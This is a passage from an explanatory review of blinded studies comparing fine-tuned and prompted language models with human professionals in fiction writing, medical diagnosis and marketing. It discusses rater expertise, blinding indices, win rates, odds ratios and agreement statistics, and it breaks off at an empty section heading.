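# Comparing fine-tuned language models with human professionals through blinded expert and consumer ratings

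## What is compared, who judges, and what blinding does

Blinded comparison is a way to judge a language model's work against that of human professionals. Researchers give both the same task, remove the labels showing who produced what, and ask judges which result is better. They have run such experiments in fiction, marketing, health advice, diagnosis and psychotherapy.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFA programmes) to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author. For each of 30 living authors, they also trained a copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the author's complete works and gave it the same brief. Readers saw two unlabelled passages, one from a writer and one from a model, and chose the better written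 one. Readers with MFA training chose the model's passage about 58% of the time, and college-educated general readers chose it about 70% of the time.

A figure like 58% depends on six choices: the sample of tasks, the model's output, the human work it is compared with, the raters, the question they are asked, and the analysis. The sample determines how far the result generalizes. A 450-word passage can show voice and sentence craft, but not whether a plot holds together over a novel. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) sampled tasks more broadly, from 44 occupations, and they took a professional seven hours on average. But each task was fully specified, while much real work consists of finding out what the client wants.

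The human work is the comparator, so a finding that a model is "better than professionals" applies only to the professionals in the study and the conditions they worked under. The MFA writers had generous conditions, with $75 a passage, a choice of which authors to imitate and no deadline, but they were writing in somebody else's voice and most were early in their careers. The famous authors themselves did not compete, because a judge might have read the original or found it online. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google system called AMIE with primary care clinicians in a Boston clinic. It took the clinicians' diagnoses and plans from their notes in patients' records, which busy clinicians write as part of routine work rather than for a comparison.

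### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one kind of work. Each example pairs an input with the output the model should give, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those outputs more probable. In the notation of *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), training minimises −Σ log p(y | x), where x is an input, y the wanted output and p the probability the model assigns to y given x. The sum shrinks as these probabilities rise. For the fiction experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained the model to reproduce the author's passage from the description.

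Prompting puts instructions and examples into the model's input without changing its weights, so their influence ends with the conversation. In the fiction experiment, the prompt contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and an outline of the content, the same material the human writers received. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same project, reports that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as prompting. Other systems wrap a prompted model in extra software. AMIE, for example, steers Google's Gemini 2.5 through five phases of a medical interview. It involves no medical fine-tuning, so its results are evidence about that combination of software and model, not about fine-tuning.

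*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a dominant view that fine-tuning mostly shifts a model's style and draws out knowledge it already had. About a thousand good examples can turn a raw model into one that follows instructions, which suggests that it learns little new from them. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) qualifies this view, finding that surface adjustments account for a large part of what such training achieves, especially in making models safer and less offensive, but not all of it.

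An older experiment shows that a confident style can mislead human judges. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on other people's conversations with ChatGPT. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, the same training brought no gain or a slight loss. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters missed their errors. When the team trained instead on some 6,000 narrow factual questions with answers, accuracy on that kind of question rose steeply. The experiment compared the models with ChatGPT rather than with professionals, and all the models are long out of date, but neither limitation changes the lesson about raters.

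Style also affects whether a rater can tell where a text came from. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages in the fiction experiment and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If a model's win rate rises after fine-tuning, the prose may have improved, or it may have lost the habits that marked it as AI-written, or both. These effects are hard to separate in fiction, even in principle, because a cliché is both a flaw and a clue to the text's origin. They are easy to separate in medicine, where advice can sound exactly like a doctor's and still be wrong.

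### Expertise and preference

These experiments often mix a question of expertise with one of preference. The first is whether the work is correct and competent by the standards of the profession, and the second is which piece a reader, patient or buyer would choose.

The first calls for expert raters, who are trained in the profession being compared. The second calls for lay raters, who lack that training and are preferably the people the work is meant to serve, in which case "consumers" or "patients" is a better name. Patients are the best judges of whether an explanation was clear and whether the doctor seemed to listen, but poor judges of whether the dose was right. Some medical experiments use patient actors, who are trained to play a patient from a written scenario. Actors make cases repeatable, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that they don't fully capture the varied ways real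 patients talk, their uneven understanding of health, their unpredictable complaints and their anxiety.

Expert and lay judges can give opposite answers about the same texts. When models were only prompted, not fine-tuned, the majority of expert judges favoured the human passage in 82.7% of the pairs that Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed, while the majority of lay judges did so in 44.0%. In their written reasons, lay judges rewarded prose that flowed and was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, a character's inner life and whether an image was justified. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The complaint is good evidence of the reader's taste, which a publisher might want to know, but as a judgement of craft or of likeness to Wallace, it penalises the writer for imitating him accurately.

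Expert raters also have tastes, which can affect their ratings when the question is loosely worded. The professionals who graded for Patwardhan and colleagues often considered structure, format and appearance as well as correctness. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its results and inspect its page layouts raised its win rate by five percentage points. Some of that gain may come from better work and some from tidier slides, and an overall verdict doesn't separate the two. Diagnoses can be checked against an outside standard. Brodeur and colleagues had three physicians review each patient's record eight weeks later to determine what the illness had been. Fiction has no such standard, so "expertise" there can only mean what trained readers agree on.

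### Blinding and how it fails

Blinding means hiding from raters whether a model or a person produced the work. The practice comes from medical trials, where knowing who received the treatment can itself alter the outcome (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024, *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*). Similarly, raters who think they know the source of a text may let that belief affect their ratings.

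Even with names removed, length, formatting and style can reveal which answer came from a model. Models tend to write at greater length than busy professionals, and AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses ran longer than the clinicians'. Headings, bullet points, stock phrases and punctuation are also clues. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Anthropic's Claude used the first person, and that xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. People also leave in typing errors, which models seldom do. In live conversation, the speed of the reply is enough to identify a model, since it can produce a paragraph in the time a person needs to read the question. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the experimenters therefore delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character for typing and 0.03 seconds per character of the previous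 message for reading, plus a random pause for thought. A 100-character reply to a 100-character message thus took at least 33 seconds to arrive.

Hiding these clues can also hide differences in quality. Brodeur and colleagues cut both lists of diagnoses to equal length for each patient and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite every management plan, human or not, in one template, so that raters would compare only the content. They checked 270 of the results by hand to make sure that the medical content was preserved. But a longer list might have been a real advantage of the model, and clear layout is part of what a reader gets in practice. Patwardhan and colleagues left style untouched so that graders saw the product as a client would, accepting weaker blinding because some graders might recognise the source.

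*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices, and found that most people do little better than chance at telling AI output from human work. There are important exceptions. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, whereas readers at a medical school managed 56% on similar statements. In a small chat experiment, participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were 85% accurate, compared with 52% for those who did not.

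Nobody can predict whether a blind will hold, so it is sensible to test it by asking raters to guess the source of each text. Petroff and colleagues recommend forcing a choice, because the share of "I don't know" answers depends heavily on how staff ask the question. In their own trial, it was 29% at one hospital and 72% at another. Their index is the share of model-written texts that raters call model-written, minus the share of human-written texts that they also call model-written. Zero means perfect blinding. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly labelled 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. If they labelled the other 28% of human proposals as AI-written, the index is 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51, which means the blind had largely failed.

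The subtraction is needed because raters who call nearly everything human will get most human texts right and most model texts wrong, even though they may be unable to tell the two apart. The index also turns negative when raters call human texts machine-made more often than they do model texts. In one study that Ramos covers, university instructors recognised machine translations only 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Had they also called, say, 72% of human translations machine-made, the index would be 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44. Their mistaken beliefs could then tilt the scores just as correct ones could, but in the opposite direction.

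In the Boston clinic, physicians guessed the source correctly in 59% of 98 cases, with a 95% interval from 49% to 69%. This is consistent with pure guessing, but also with physicians recognizing the source in a considerable share of cases. A correct guess also does not prove that a surface clue revealed the source. A physician who finds one plan more practical may infer that a clinician wrote it, in which case the guess reflects the difference in quality that the experiment was meant to measure. Asking raters to explain their guesses helps distinguish these cases, and asking only after they have submitted their ratings keeps the question from prompting them to look for clues while rating.

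Raters working at home can now also defeat the blinding by asking a chatbot which texts are AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) showed that general-purpose models identify AI writing as well as specialised detectors do. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones in English. The risk is plausible, since Chakrabarty and colleagues already had to screen their raters' written explanations for AI use.

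### Pairs, scores and agreement

A pairwise comparison asks which of two pieces of work is better. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which raters choose its work. People find it easier to choose between two things than to grade one, and their choices reveal small differences. But a win rate doesn't measure absolute quality or the size of the difference. A model can win when both answers are bad, and a narrow win counts the same as a large one. The result also depends on how ties are counted. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, reached 47.6% only when ties counted along with wins.

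A pointwise rating scores one piece of work on its own, usually from 1 to 5. It shows whether both answers were acceptable, but it obscures small differences because scores bunch near the top and one rater's 4 is another's 3. Brodeur and colleagues collected both pointwise ratings and side-by-side comparisons. In the side-by-side comparisons, the plans of AMIE and the clinicians looked similar in overall quality. Pointwise ratings of specific qualities showed that the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

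Small experiments leave wide uncertainty. If a model wins 60 of 100 independent pairs, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 50% to 70%. The model might be clearly better or barely better. With 600 wins in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 57% to 63%. Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not when the same few raters judge many of them. An interval that includes 50% doesn't show that the model and the professionals are equal, and a claim that the model is "no worse" needs a margin fixed in advance.

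Some studies report odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. Odds ratios, which divide one set of odds by another, make differences look larger. For likeness to the original author's style, Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.16 in favour of the fine-tuned model among MFA-trained readers. The model's estimated win rate was 74%, so readers chose it about 2.8 times as often as the human writer, not eight times. The odds ratio is roughly 2.8 squared because it divides the model's odds of being chosen (2.8 to 1) by the human writer's (1 to 2.8).

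Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs. If each picks the model half the time, they would agree on 50 pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. If each picks the model 80% of the time, they would agree on 68 pairs by chance, and kappa is only 0.06. Raw agreement, such as the 71% between experts that Patwardhan and colleagues report, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the chance level.

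On writing quality in the prompted condition, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. Agreement as low as 0.08 would be alarming in a test of expert judgment, because it would suggest that the raters shared no standard. When raters are asked which passage they prefer, it mostly means that tastes differ, and a large enough sample can still estimate which passage more people would choose.

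## Fiction: models trained on one author's books against writers from leading MFA programmes

A legal dispute motivated the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Authors have sued AI companies for copying their books as training data, and American courts deciding whether such copying is fair use consider its effect on the market for the originals. A model that imitates a novelist well enough to please readers might compete with that novelist's books. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then compared models with trained writers, both with prompting alone and after fine-tuning the models on each author's books.

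### The brief, the pairs and the readers

Five doctoral students in English literature helped the team choose 50 authors with distinctive voices, from Virginia Woolf and Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang and Sally Rooney. For each author, the team took one published passage and wrote a brief describing its content in detail. Writers and models then had to write a new passage with that content in the author's voice. One brief, based on Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, describes a narrator who buys a video recorder on September 11, 2001, loses a friend in the attacks and takes comfort in footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. The brief supplied Moshfegh's events and characters, so writers and models competed on the prose. Each brief also set a length, so length was little help in telling whether a person or a model had written a passage.

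For each author, three MFA writers each wrote one passage, which produced 150 human passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of 2024, also wrote one passage each per author from the same brief. Each human passage was paired with one machine passage, making 150 pairs. The fine-tuning condition covered only the 30 living authors. The model fine-tuned on each author's books wrote one passage, which was paired with each of the three human passages for that author, making another 90 pairs.

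The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Readers judged a pair on either quality or style. For quality, they chose the better-written passage, using coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it in voice and style. On each question, three experts and 19 general readers judged each of the 150 prompted pairs, and three experts and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 fine-tuned pairs, for a total of 10,920 judgements across both questions.

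### From an author's books to a model

The team built each of the 30 models in the same way:

1. They bought the author's e-books and converted them to plain text.
2. They split the text at its paragraph breaks and rejoined the pieces into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o divided the few that ran longer, with instructions to delete nothing.
3. GPT-4o described each passage: what happens, in what order, who appears, and whether the narration is in the first or third person.
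4. Each description became the input of a training example, under an instruction to write a passage of so many words about this content in the author's style. The author's real passage became the wanted output. Researchers call this instruction back-translation, because it starts from a finished answer and works back to a request that could have produced it.
5. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's examples. Training usually ran through the data three times, but only once for Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro, Salman Rushdie and Haruki Murakami, who had written more or longer books.
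6. They gave the finished model the description of the contest passage, which they had kept out of the training examples, and collected its version.

The researchers used GPT-4o because it was the only one of the three models that outsiders could fine-tune in this way. The training data ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tony Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk, and training cost between $22 and $273 per author. Within this range, models trained on more text did not win more often, and the amount of training data accounted for less than 2% of the variation in win rates between authors.

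### The experts change sides

The experts clearly preferred the human writers when the models were only prompted, but they preferred the model after fine-tuning. An odds ratio above 1 means a preference for the model over the human writers. The win rates for prompting are averages over the three models.

| Condition and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: model's win rate | Experts: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: model's win rate | General readers: kappa |
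|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

When the models were only prompted, general readers had no preference on style but preferred the machine prose on quality. They moved further towards it after fine-tuning.

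The averages for prompting combine models that performed very differently. On quality, the experts chose Claude's passages 43% of the time, with an interval from 33% to 54%, so prompted Claude may have been about as good as the MFA writers. They chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's passages only 19% of the time. Since the team fine-tuned GPT-4o, the fairest measure of fine-tuning's effect is GPT-4o's own change, from 19% to 58% among experts and from 62% to 70% among general readers. This comparison is still imperfect because the prompted figure covers 50 authors and the fine-tuned figure covers 30.

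The experts' kappa of 0.67 on fine-tuned quality means that any two of them agreed on about 84% of pairs. Most pairs therefore had a winner that the experts could agree on, so the 58% does not reflect random choices between equally good passages. The winner was the model's passage somewhat more often than the human's. The general readers, with a kappa of 0.12, agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

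Results for individual authors need more caution. The model won more than half of the quality judgements for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers made 63 of the 72 judgements per author, so this count mostly reflects their taste. It is also based on only one machine passage per author. The Tulathimutte passage won only 18% of its style comparisons, although the researchers praise its ribald vocabulary as characteristic of him. They suggest that some idiosyncratic voices are hard to imitate. That may be true, but one passage is too few to tell whether Tulathimutte is hard to imitate or the sample was unlucky.

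### From odds ratios to win rates

The researchers describe the experts' odds ratio of 8.16 on style as an eightfold preference, although it corresponds to a win rate of 74%. The layout of their data inflates the figure. Each judgement fills two rows, one for the machine passage and one for the human passage, with a 1 for the passage the reader chose and a 0 for the other. The regression compares the odds of a 1 in the machine rows with the odds in the human rows.

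If the model's win rate is p, the odds in the machine rows are p / (1 − p). The human passage wins whenever the machine passage loses, so the odds in the human rows are (1 − p) / p. Dividing one by the other gives

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

The odds ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds of winning. The experts' unrounded win rate on quality is 0.578, so the odds are 0.578 / 0.422, or about 1.37. Squaring this gives about 1.88, compared with the published 1.87. Conversely, the win rate is r / (1 + r), where r is the square root of the odds ratio. The general readers' odds ratio of 16.65 has a square root of 4.08, which gives a win rate of 4.08 / 5.08, or 80%.

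The same conversion gives a smaller figure for the experts' preference for human writing over prompted text. The reported "six- to eight-fold preferences" mean that experts chose the human passage about two and a half times as often as the machine one, which is still a large margin.

The 95% interval for the experts' verdict on fine-tuned quality is 1.16 to 3.02 as an odds ratio, or 52% to 64% as a win rate, and is probably too narrow. It is based on 270 expert judgements of only 30 machine passages, nine for each. The standard errors account for each reader judging many pairs, but not for three experts judging the same pair. Because the experts agreed so much, each extra judgement of a pair adds little information. A rough allowance for their agreement widens the interval to about 49% to 67%, and allowing for the repeated use of each machine passage would widen it further. The registered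 plan included a separate term for each prompt, which might have accounted for some of this dependence, but that kind of model failed to converge and the team replaced it.

With the same allowance, the style result still clearly favours the model, at about 67% to 82%. This is strong evidence that experts found the fine-tuned passages closer to the author's voice than the human imitations. Their judgements of quality are compatible with anything from a tie to a clear lead for the model.

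### Better prose or a better disguise

The experts may have changed sides because fine-tuning improved the prose, because it hid the machine, or for both reasons.

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, which score a text by how likely it is to be AI-written. They counted a passage as flagged if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, or one passage out of 30. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human passage.

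A detector can test part of the blinding by checking whether the text contains a statistical trace of its origin. It cannot show whether a reader noticed the trace, and many readers miss it. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* discusses a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which participants identified AI-written poems with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. It is more reassuring when a detector finds nothing, because a text with few statistical traces probably gives human readers few clues too. Even then, the result applies only to the detector as it was in 2025.

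The team also tested whether experts penalised passages that Pangram scored as machine-like. In the prompted condition, a passage that scored 1 had lower odds of being chosen by an expert than one that scored 0, by a factor of 6.3 on style (odds ratio 0.16) and 7.5 on quality (odds ratio 0.13). Human passages nearly always scored 0 and prompted ones nearly always scored 1, so the score was little more than a label for human or machine, and the result doesn't explain why experts preferred the human passages. After fine-tuning, only one passage was still flagged, which left almost nothing to test. The estimated win rate of a high-scoring fine-tuned passage was 68% on quality, with an interval from 37% to 89%.

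The analysis of clichés comes closer to an explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the clichés in each passage, two of the researchers separately reviewed the lists, and the team kept only the phrases that both accepted as clichés. Cliché density, the share of a passage's words that fall inside these phrases, correlated at 0.60 with Pangram's score across all 330 passages. It accounted for 16.4% of the link between that score and the experts' choices in the prompted condition, but only 1.3% after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the experts came to favour the models' writing because fine-tuning removed such quirks. Clichés probably did matter, but they left more than four fifths of the link unexplained, and adding two more measures of style raised the explained share only to about a quarter.

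The experts' written reasons suggest that fine-tuning also improved the prose. All three experts who compared GPT-4o's prompted imitation of Tulathimutte with a human one preferred the human version. They objected to similes about tarot cards and an overcooked noodle, and to an ending that explained what the reader had just read. All three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human passage. Two praised a narrator who sounded like the character, and the third praised the humour and the stronger ending. These remarks are good evidence of improvement because they concern craft and are tied to particular lines, although a reader who suspects a machine can also find respectable literary reasons for disliking its work.

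General readers provide the best evidence that fine-tuning improved the style. They chose GPT-4o's passage as closer to the original 53% of the time before fine-tuning and 80% of the time after it. They had not marked down the prompted passages, so this rise can't be explained by AI writing becoming harder to recognise, and the imitation itself must have improved. The experts' change of view on quality could reflect better writing, AI text that was harder to recognise, or both. Asking each expert to guess the source after choosing would have helped separate these explanations, but the task did not include a guess.

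### Was the contest fair?

The researchers had GPT-4o correct the grammar, spelling and punctuation of the fine-tuned passages, along with any "awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". Fine-tuning sometimes leaves a model's output ungrammatical or slightly inconsistent, and they did not want this to influence readers. In rare cases they also regenerated a passage because the first version copied a phrase from the original or left out part of the content. The human passages kept their errors, such as "fanatasizing" in one published example and "status" where the writer meant "statue" in another. Any publisher would correct such errors, so editing the machine text was realistic, but a fair comparison required the same edit to the human text. The advantage from editing matters most for the quality ratings, where the experts' margin was small and fluency was one of the stated criteria.

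The writers also received only 20 sample passages, while the model had trained on everything the author had published, including the rest of the book from which the contest passage came. Its imitation of Junot Díaz used "fukú" and "las plagas", and one expert cited these words as signs of likeness. The fine-tuning data excluded the contest passage, but GPT-4o may have seen it in its original training, which may have included the book. In GPT-4o's prompted version of the Moshfegh passage, the friend on the telephone asks "Can we talk later?", words that appear in the original but not in the brief. The phrase is common, so this may be chance. After fine-tuning, the team checked for copying and found that phrases shared with the author's works made up between 0% and 10.2% of each passage, with some of the overlap coming from the brief.

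Whether unequal knowledge makes the comparison unfair depends on the question it is meant to answer. It is realistic for a dispute about markets, because a company that owns an author's books can train on all of them. It does not show who writes better from the same material. The prompted condition comes closer to testing that, and the experts preferred the humans' writing in that condition. But the writers were not limited to the 20 samples, because they chose which authors to imitate and knew some of them well.

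The researchers used the writers as judges because a good writer is likely to be a good reader, and MFA students also teach writing to undergraduates. But this meant that contestants judged their rivals. A writer who had just imitated Roxane Gay may have compared other imitations with their own, and writers from a small group of programmes may have recognised one another's prose. Any loyalty probably favoured the human passages, as one writer said afterwards that "you want to always be picking the person". Such a bias would make the fine-tuned model's wins more impressive, but nobody can tell how large it was. Chakrabarty and Dhillon wanted more experts, but many writers refused to work with AI researchers.

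The team defends using MFA writers to represent the profession by noting that 17 of the 20 young novelists the *New Yorker* singled out in 2010 held an MFA, and that writers without formal training are hard to sample systematically. Several participants have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers. But they were aged 25 to 35, and the task was imitation. Chakrabarty and Dhillon defend imitation as a normal part of a writer's apprenticeship, citing George Saunders's remark that students arrive at his writing programme imitating other writers. They also concede that their experts may not be very good mimics. This is one reason not to read the style result as a ranking of talent, since an excellent novelist can be a poor mimic.

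### The companion paper and the writers' reactions

The companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon uses the same expert judgements but gives different percentages. It reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of prompted pairs and AI writing in 62.2% of fine-tuned pairs, whereas the larger paper's win rates imply 73% and 58%. The companion paper decides each pair by majority vote, while the larger paper counts individual judgements. When two of three experts prefer the model's passage, the companion paper counts the pair as a win for the model and ignores the third expert's vote.

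Taking a majority vote generally pushes percentages away from 50%. If three readers independently choose the model with probability p, the probability that most of them choose it is p² × (3 − 2p). For p = 0.58, that is 0.62. Real experts are not independent, so the close match with the published figure is partly luck. The 62% does not come from a second experiment and is not stronger evidence than the 58%.

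The general readers did differ between the papers. The companion paper used 131 of them, five per pair, and found no significant difference between experts and general readers after fine-tuning. With 516 readers, the gap between the two groups on quality (58% against 70%) was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), although both had come to prefer the same side.

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the writers were interviewed for an hour each. Each had received 15 pairs of passages beforehand. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. Several were shaken. One, who had expected to recognise AI prose, reported feeling horrified, and another began searching their own work for something no machine could mimic. The writers were reacting to a selection that made the AI look stronger than it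 had been, because the AI had won all 15 pairs and some came from the prompted condition, which humans had mostly won.

The interviews suggest that some writers gave the task less than their best, and that some judges applied a standard they would not defend on reflection. One writer admitted to looking mainly for readability, and perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more original one. Another said that when short pieces are read out of context, a first impression of polish often dominates. A third described the task as paid work under time constraints, although the study had set no deadline. Others, asked what human writing was still for, pointed to the thinking that happens while one writes, which a blind comparison of finished passages cannot measure.

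### From short passages to the book market

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that training a model on one author's works to imitate that author should not count as fair use. They calculate that training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while an MFA writer paid at the study's rate would earn $25,000 for that many words. The $81 excludes the work of shaping the raw text into a book, which may be most of the work. The experiment supports the claim that fine-tuned imitations can compete with human ones over a few hundred words. It did not test whether anyone would buy a novel assembled from such passages, or whether readers would still prefer the machine's prose if they knew its source. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports that in another study readers often no longer preferred the machine's prose when they knew its source.

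As outside support, the researchers cite a quiz that the *New York Times* published on March 9, 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-generated text. According to Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, the journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson compiled five pairs of short passages, with Cormac McCarthy, Ursula Le Guin and Carl Sagan among the human writers. Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* (2026) reports that the pairs covered literary fiction, fantasy, science writing, historical fiction and poetry, and that readers picked the passage they liked more rather than guessing which was AI-written.

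The human writers in the quiz were far more eminent than MFA students, but the procedure did not show them at their best. The *Times* asked an AI model to choose a piece of strong writing and then write its own version. mleddy (2026) objects in *AI or Humans?* that Claude therefore picked the human samples, that not all of them are especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one at once. Readers also knew from the quiz's title that each pair compared a human writer with an AI.

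The large number of readers makes the 54% very precise for these five pairs, but five pairs are a tiny sample of writing. If a better human passage in one pair had cut the AI's share of that pair from 60% to 40%, the overall figure would have fallen four points to 50%, erasing the AI's lead.

The quiz is also weak support for the findings on fine-tuning, because the model was prompted and wrote in what the *Times* called its own voice. Its result is most comparable to that of the general readers who judged prompted passages on quality and chose the machine's 57% of the time. Both results suggest that many readers mildly prefer short passages of prompted AI prose. According to FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026), such passages require no sustained coherence, and longer ones will probably favour human writers, at least for now.

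## Marketing: customer needs judged by analysts, and wine descriptions judged by sales

Marketing has firmer tests of quality than fiction, because research firms train their analysts to a written standard and retailers can measure how much a text sells. Two experiments with fine-tuned models each used one of these tests. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2026), Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser had professional analysts grade statements of what customers want. In the other experiment, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago sent newsletters to a wine retailer's customers and recorded their purchases, according to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*.

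### What counts as a customer need

Companies that want to improve a product often hire analysts to read customer interviews and online reviews and work out what customers are trying to achieve. The analysts write each finding as a customer need, a short statement of a benefit that doesn't specify how to provide it. For example, cinema-goers need a clear view of the screen, and raised rows of seats are one way to provide it.

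The wording of a customer need matters because designers work from it. "Ease of use" is too vague, since it fits almost any product and suggests nothing in particular. "Able to dry in 20 minutes at 70% humidity" is a specification, so it closes off other ideas. In a project on wood stain, a reviewer liked a stain that goes on pink, and the analyst formulated the need well as "Able to see what surface areas I have already covered." A designer could meet that need with a colour, a sheen or something nobody has tried.

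Customers rarely state their needs this directly. One customer complained that a new toothbrush lacked the old one's 30-second timer, and an analyst inferred a need to know how long to spend on each step of brushing. The work is slow, and analysts miss some needs. In a 1993 study by Abbie Griffin and John Hauser, which established the method the industry still uses, each analyst found on average 54% of the needs that the whole group eventually identified.

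### Training on past projects

The training examples came from a market research firm with more than 35 years of experience in this work. Eastwood identifies the firm as Applied Marketing Science in *Large language models can help professionals identify customer needs*. It supplied 1,549 pairs, each containing a customer's words and the need its analysts had drawn from them. The pairs covered ten kinds of product, including hearing aids, activewear and snow removal equipment. Timoshenko and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the pairs, about 1,240, and used the rest to check its progress.

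They also added 47 sentences that contained no need, with an empty pair of brackets as the correct output. They had nearly 12,000 such sentences, but using too many made the model miss real needs, while with too few it output needs that weren't there.

The team fine-tuned Vicuna 13B, a small open model, in about eight hours on four rented processors. For comparison, they tested Vicuna without fine-tuning, prompting it to identify a customer need in the review or return empty brackets if there was none. They saw no improvement in early trials when they added a definition and examples to the prompt.

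### What the analysts scored

The main test used wood stain, which the fine-tuning data did not include. The human-written customer needs came from a project that the firm had completed for a paying client, so the models were compared with ordinary professional work. The judges were three analysts from the same firm who had not worked on that project. For each of 150 review sentences, they saw three statements in random order: one from the original analysts, one from the prompted model and one from the fine-tuned model. They answered yes or no to three questions about each statement, and the majority decided.

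Only 90 of the 150 sentences had produced a need in the original project. For the other 60, the team had no analyst's statement to show, so it inserted a real need chosen at random from elsewhere in the project. Such a need can still be well worded, but it has nothing to do with the review beside it. The 90 sentences therefore give the fairest comparison:

| Share of statements that the judges accepted | Analysts | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
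|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies as a customer need | 81% | 33% | 92% |
| Has enough detail | 94% | 73% | 89% |
| Follows from the review | 91% | 90% | 98% |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference on the first criterion. The prompted model was already about as faithful to the reviews as the analysts were, but it tended to paraphrase the customer or propose a solution. For the pink wood stain, it wrote "Easy to see coverage", which is on topic but has too little substance.

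The evidence that the fine-tuned model beat the analysts is weaker than the evidence that it beat the prompted model. Over all 150 sentences, its statements qualified as customer needs 92% of the time, against 83% for the analysts (p = 0.02). Timoshenko and colleagues also report a significant lead on faithfulness to the review (p = 0.01), but their test statistic matches a sample of 150, and this comparison used only 90 sentences. The p-value for 90 sentences is about 0.05. On detail, the results for the 90 sentences are consistent with the model being anywhere from about 14 percentage points worse than the analysts to slightly better.

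In a second blinded test, on toothbrushes and toothpaste, the fine-tuned model led the analysts by much more on two of the three criteria. Some of that lead probably arose because the analysts had started with a list of 86 needs and matched them to review sentences, so their statements fitted each sentence less closely than if they had written a new one for it. The model's scores were similar in both tests, which is better evidence than the larger lead that its skill carries over to new products.

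### Finding all the needs

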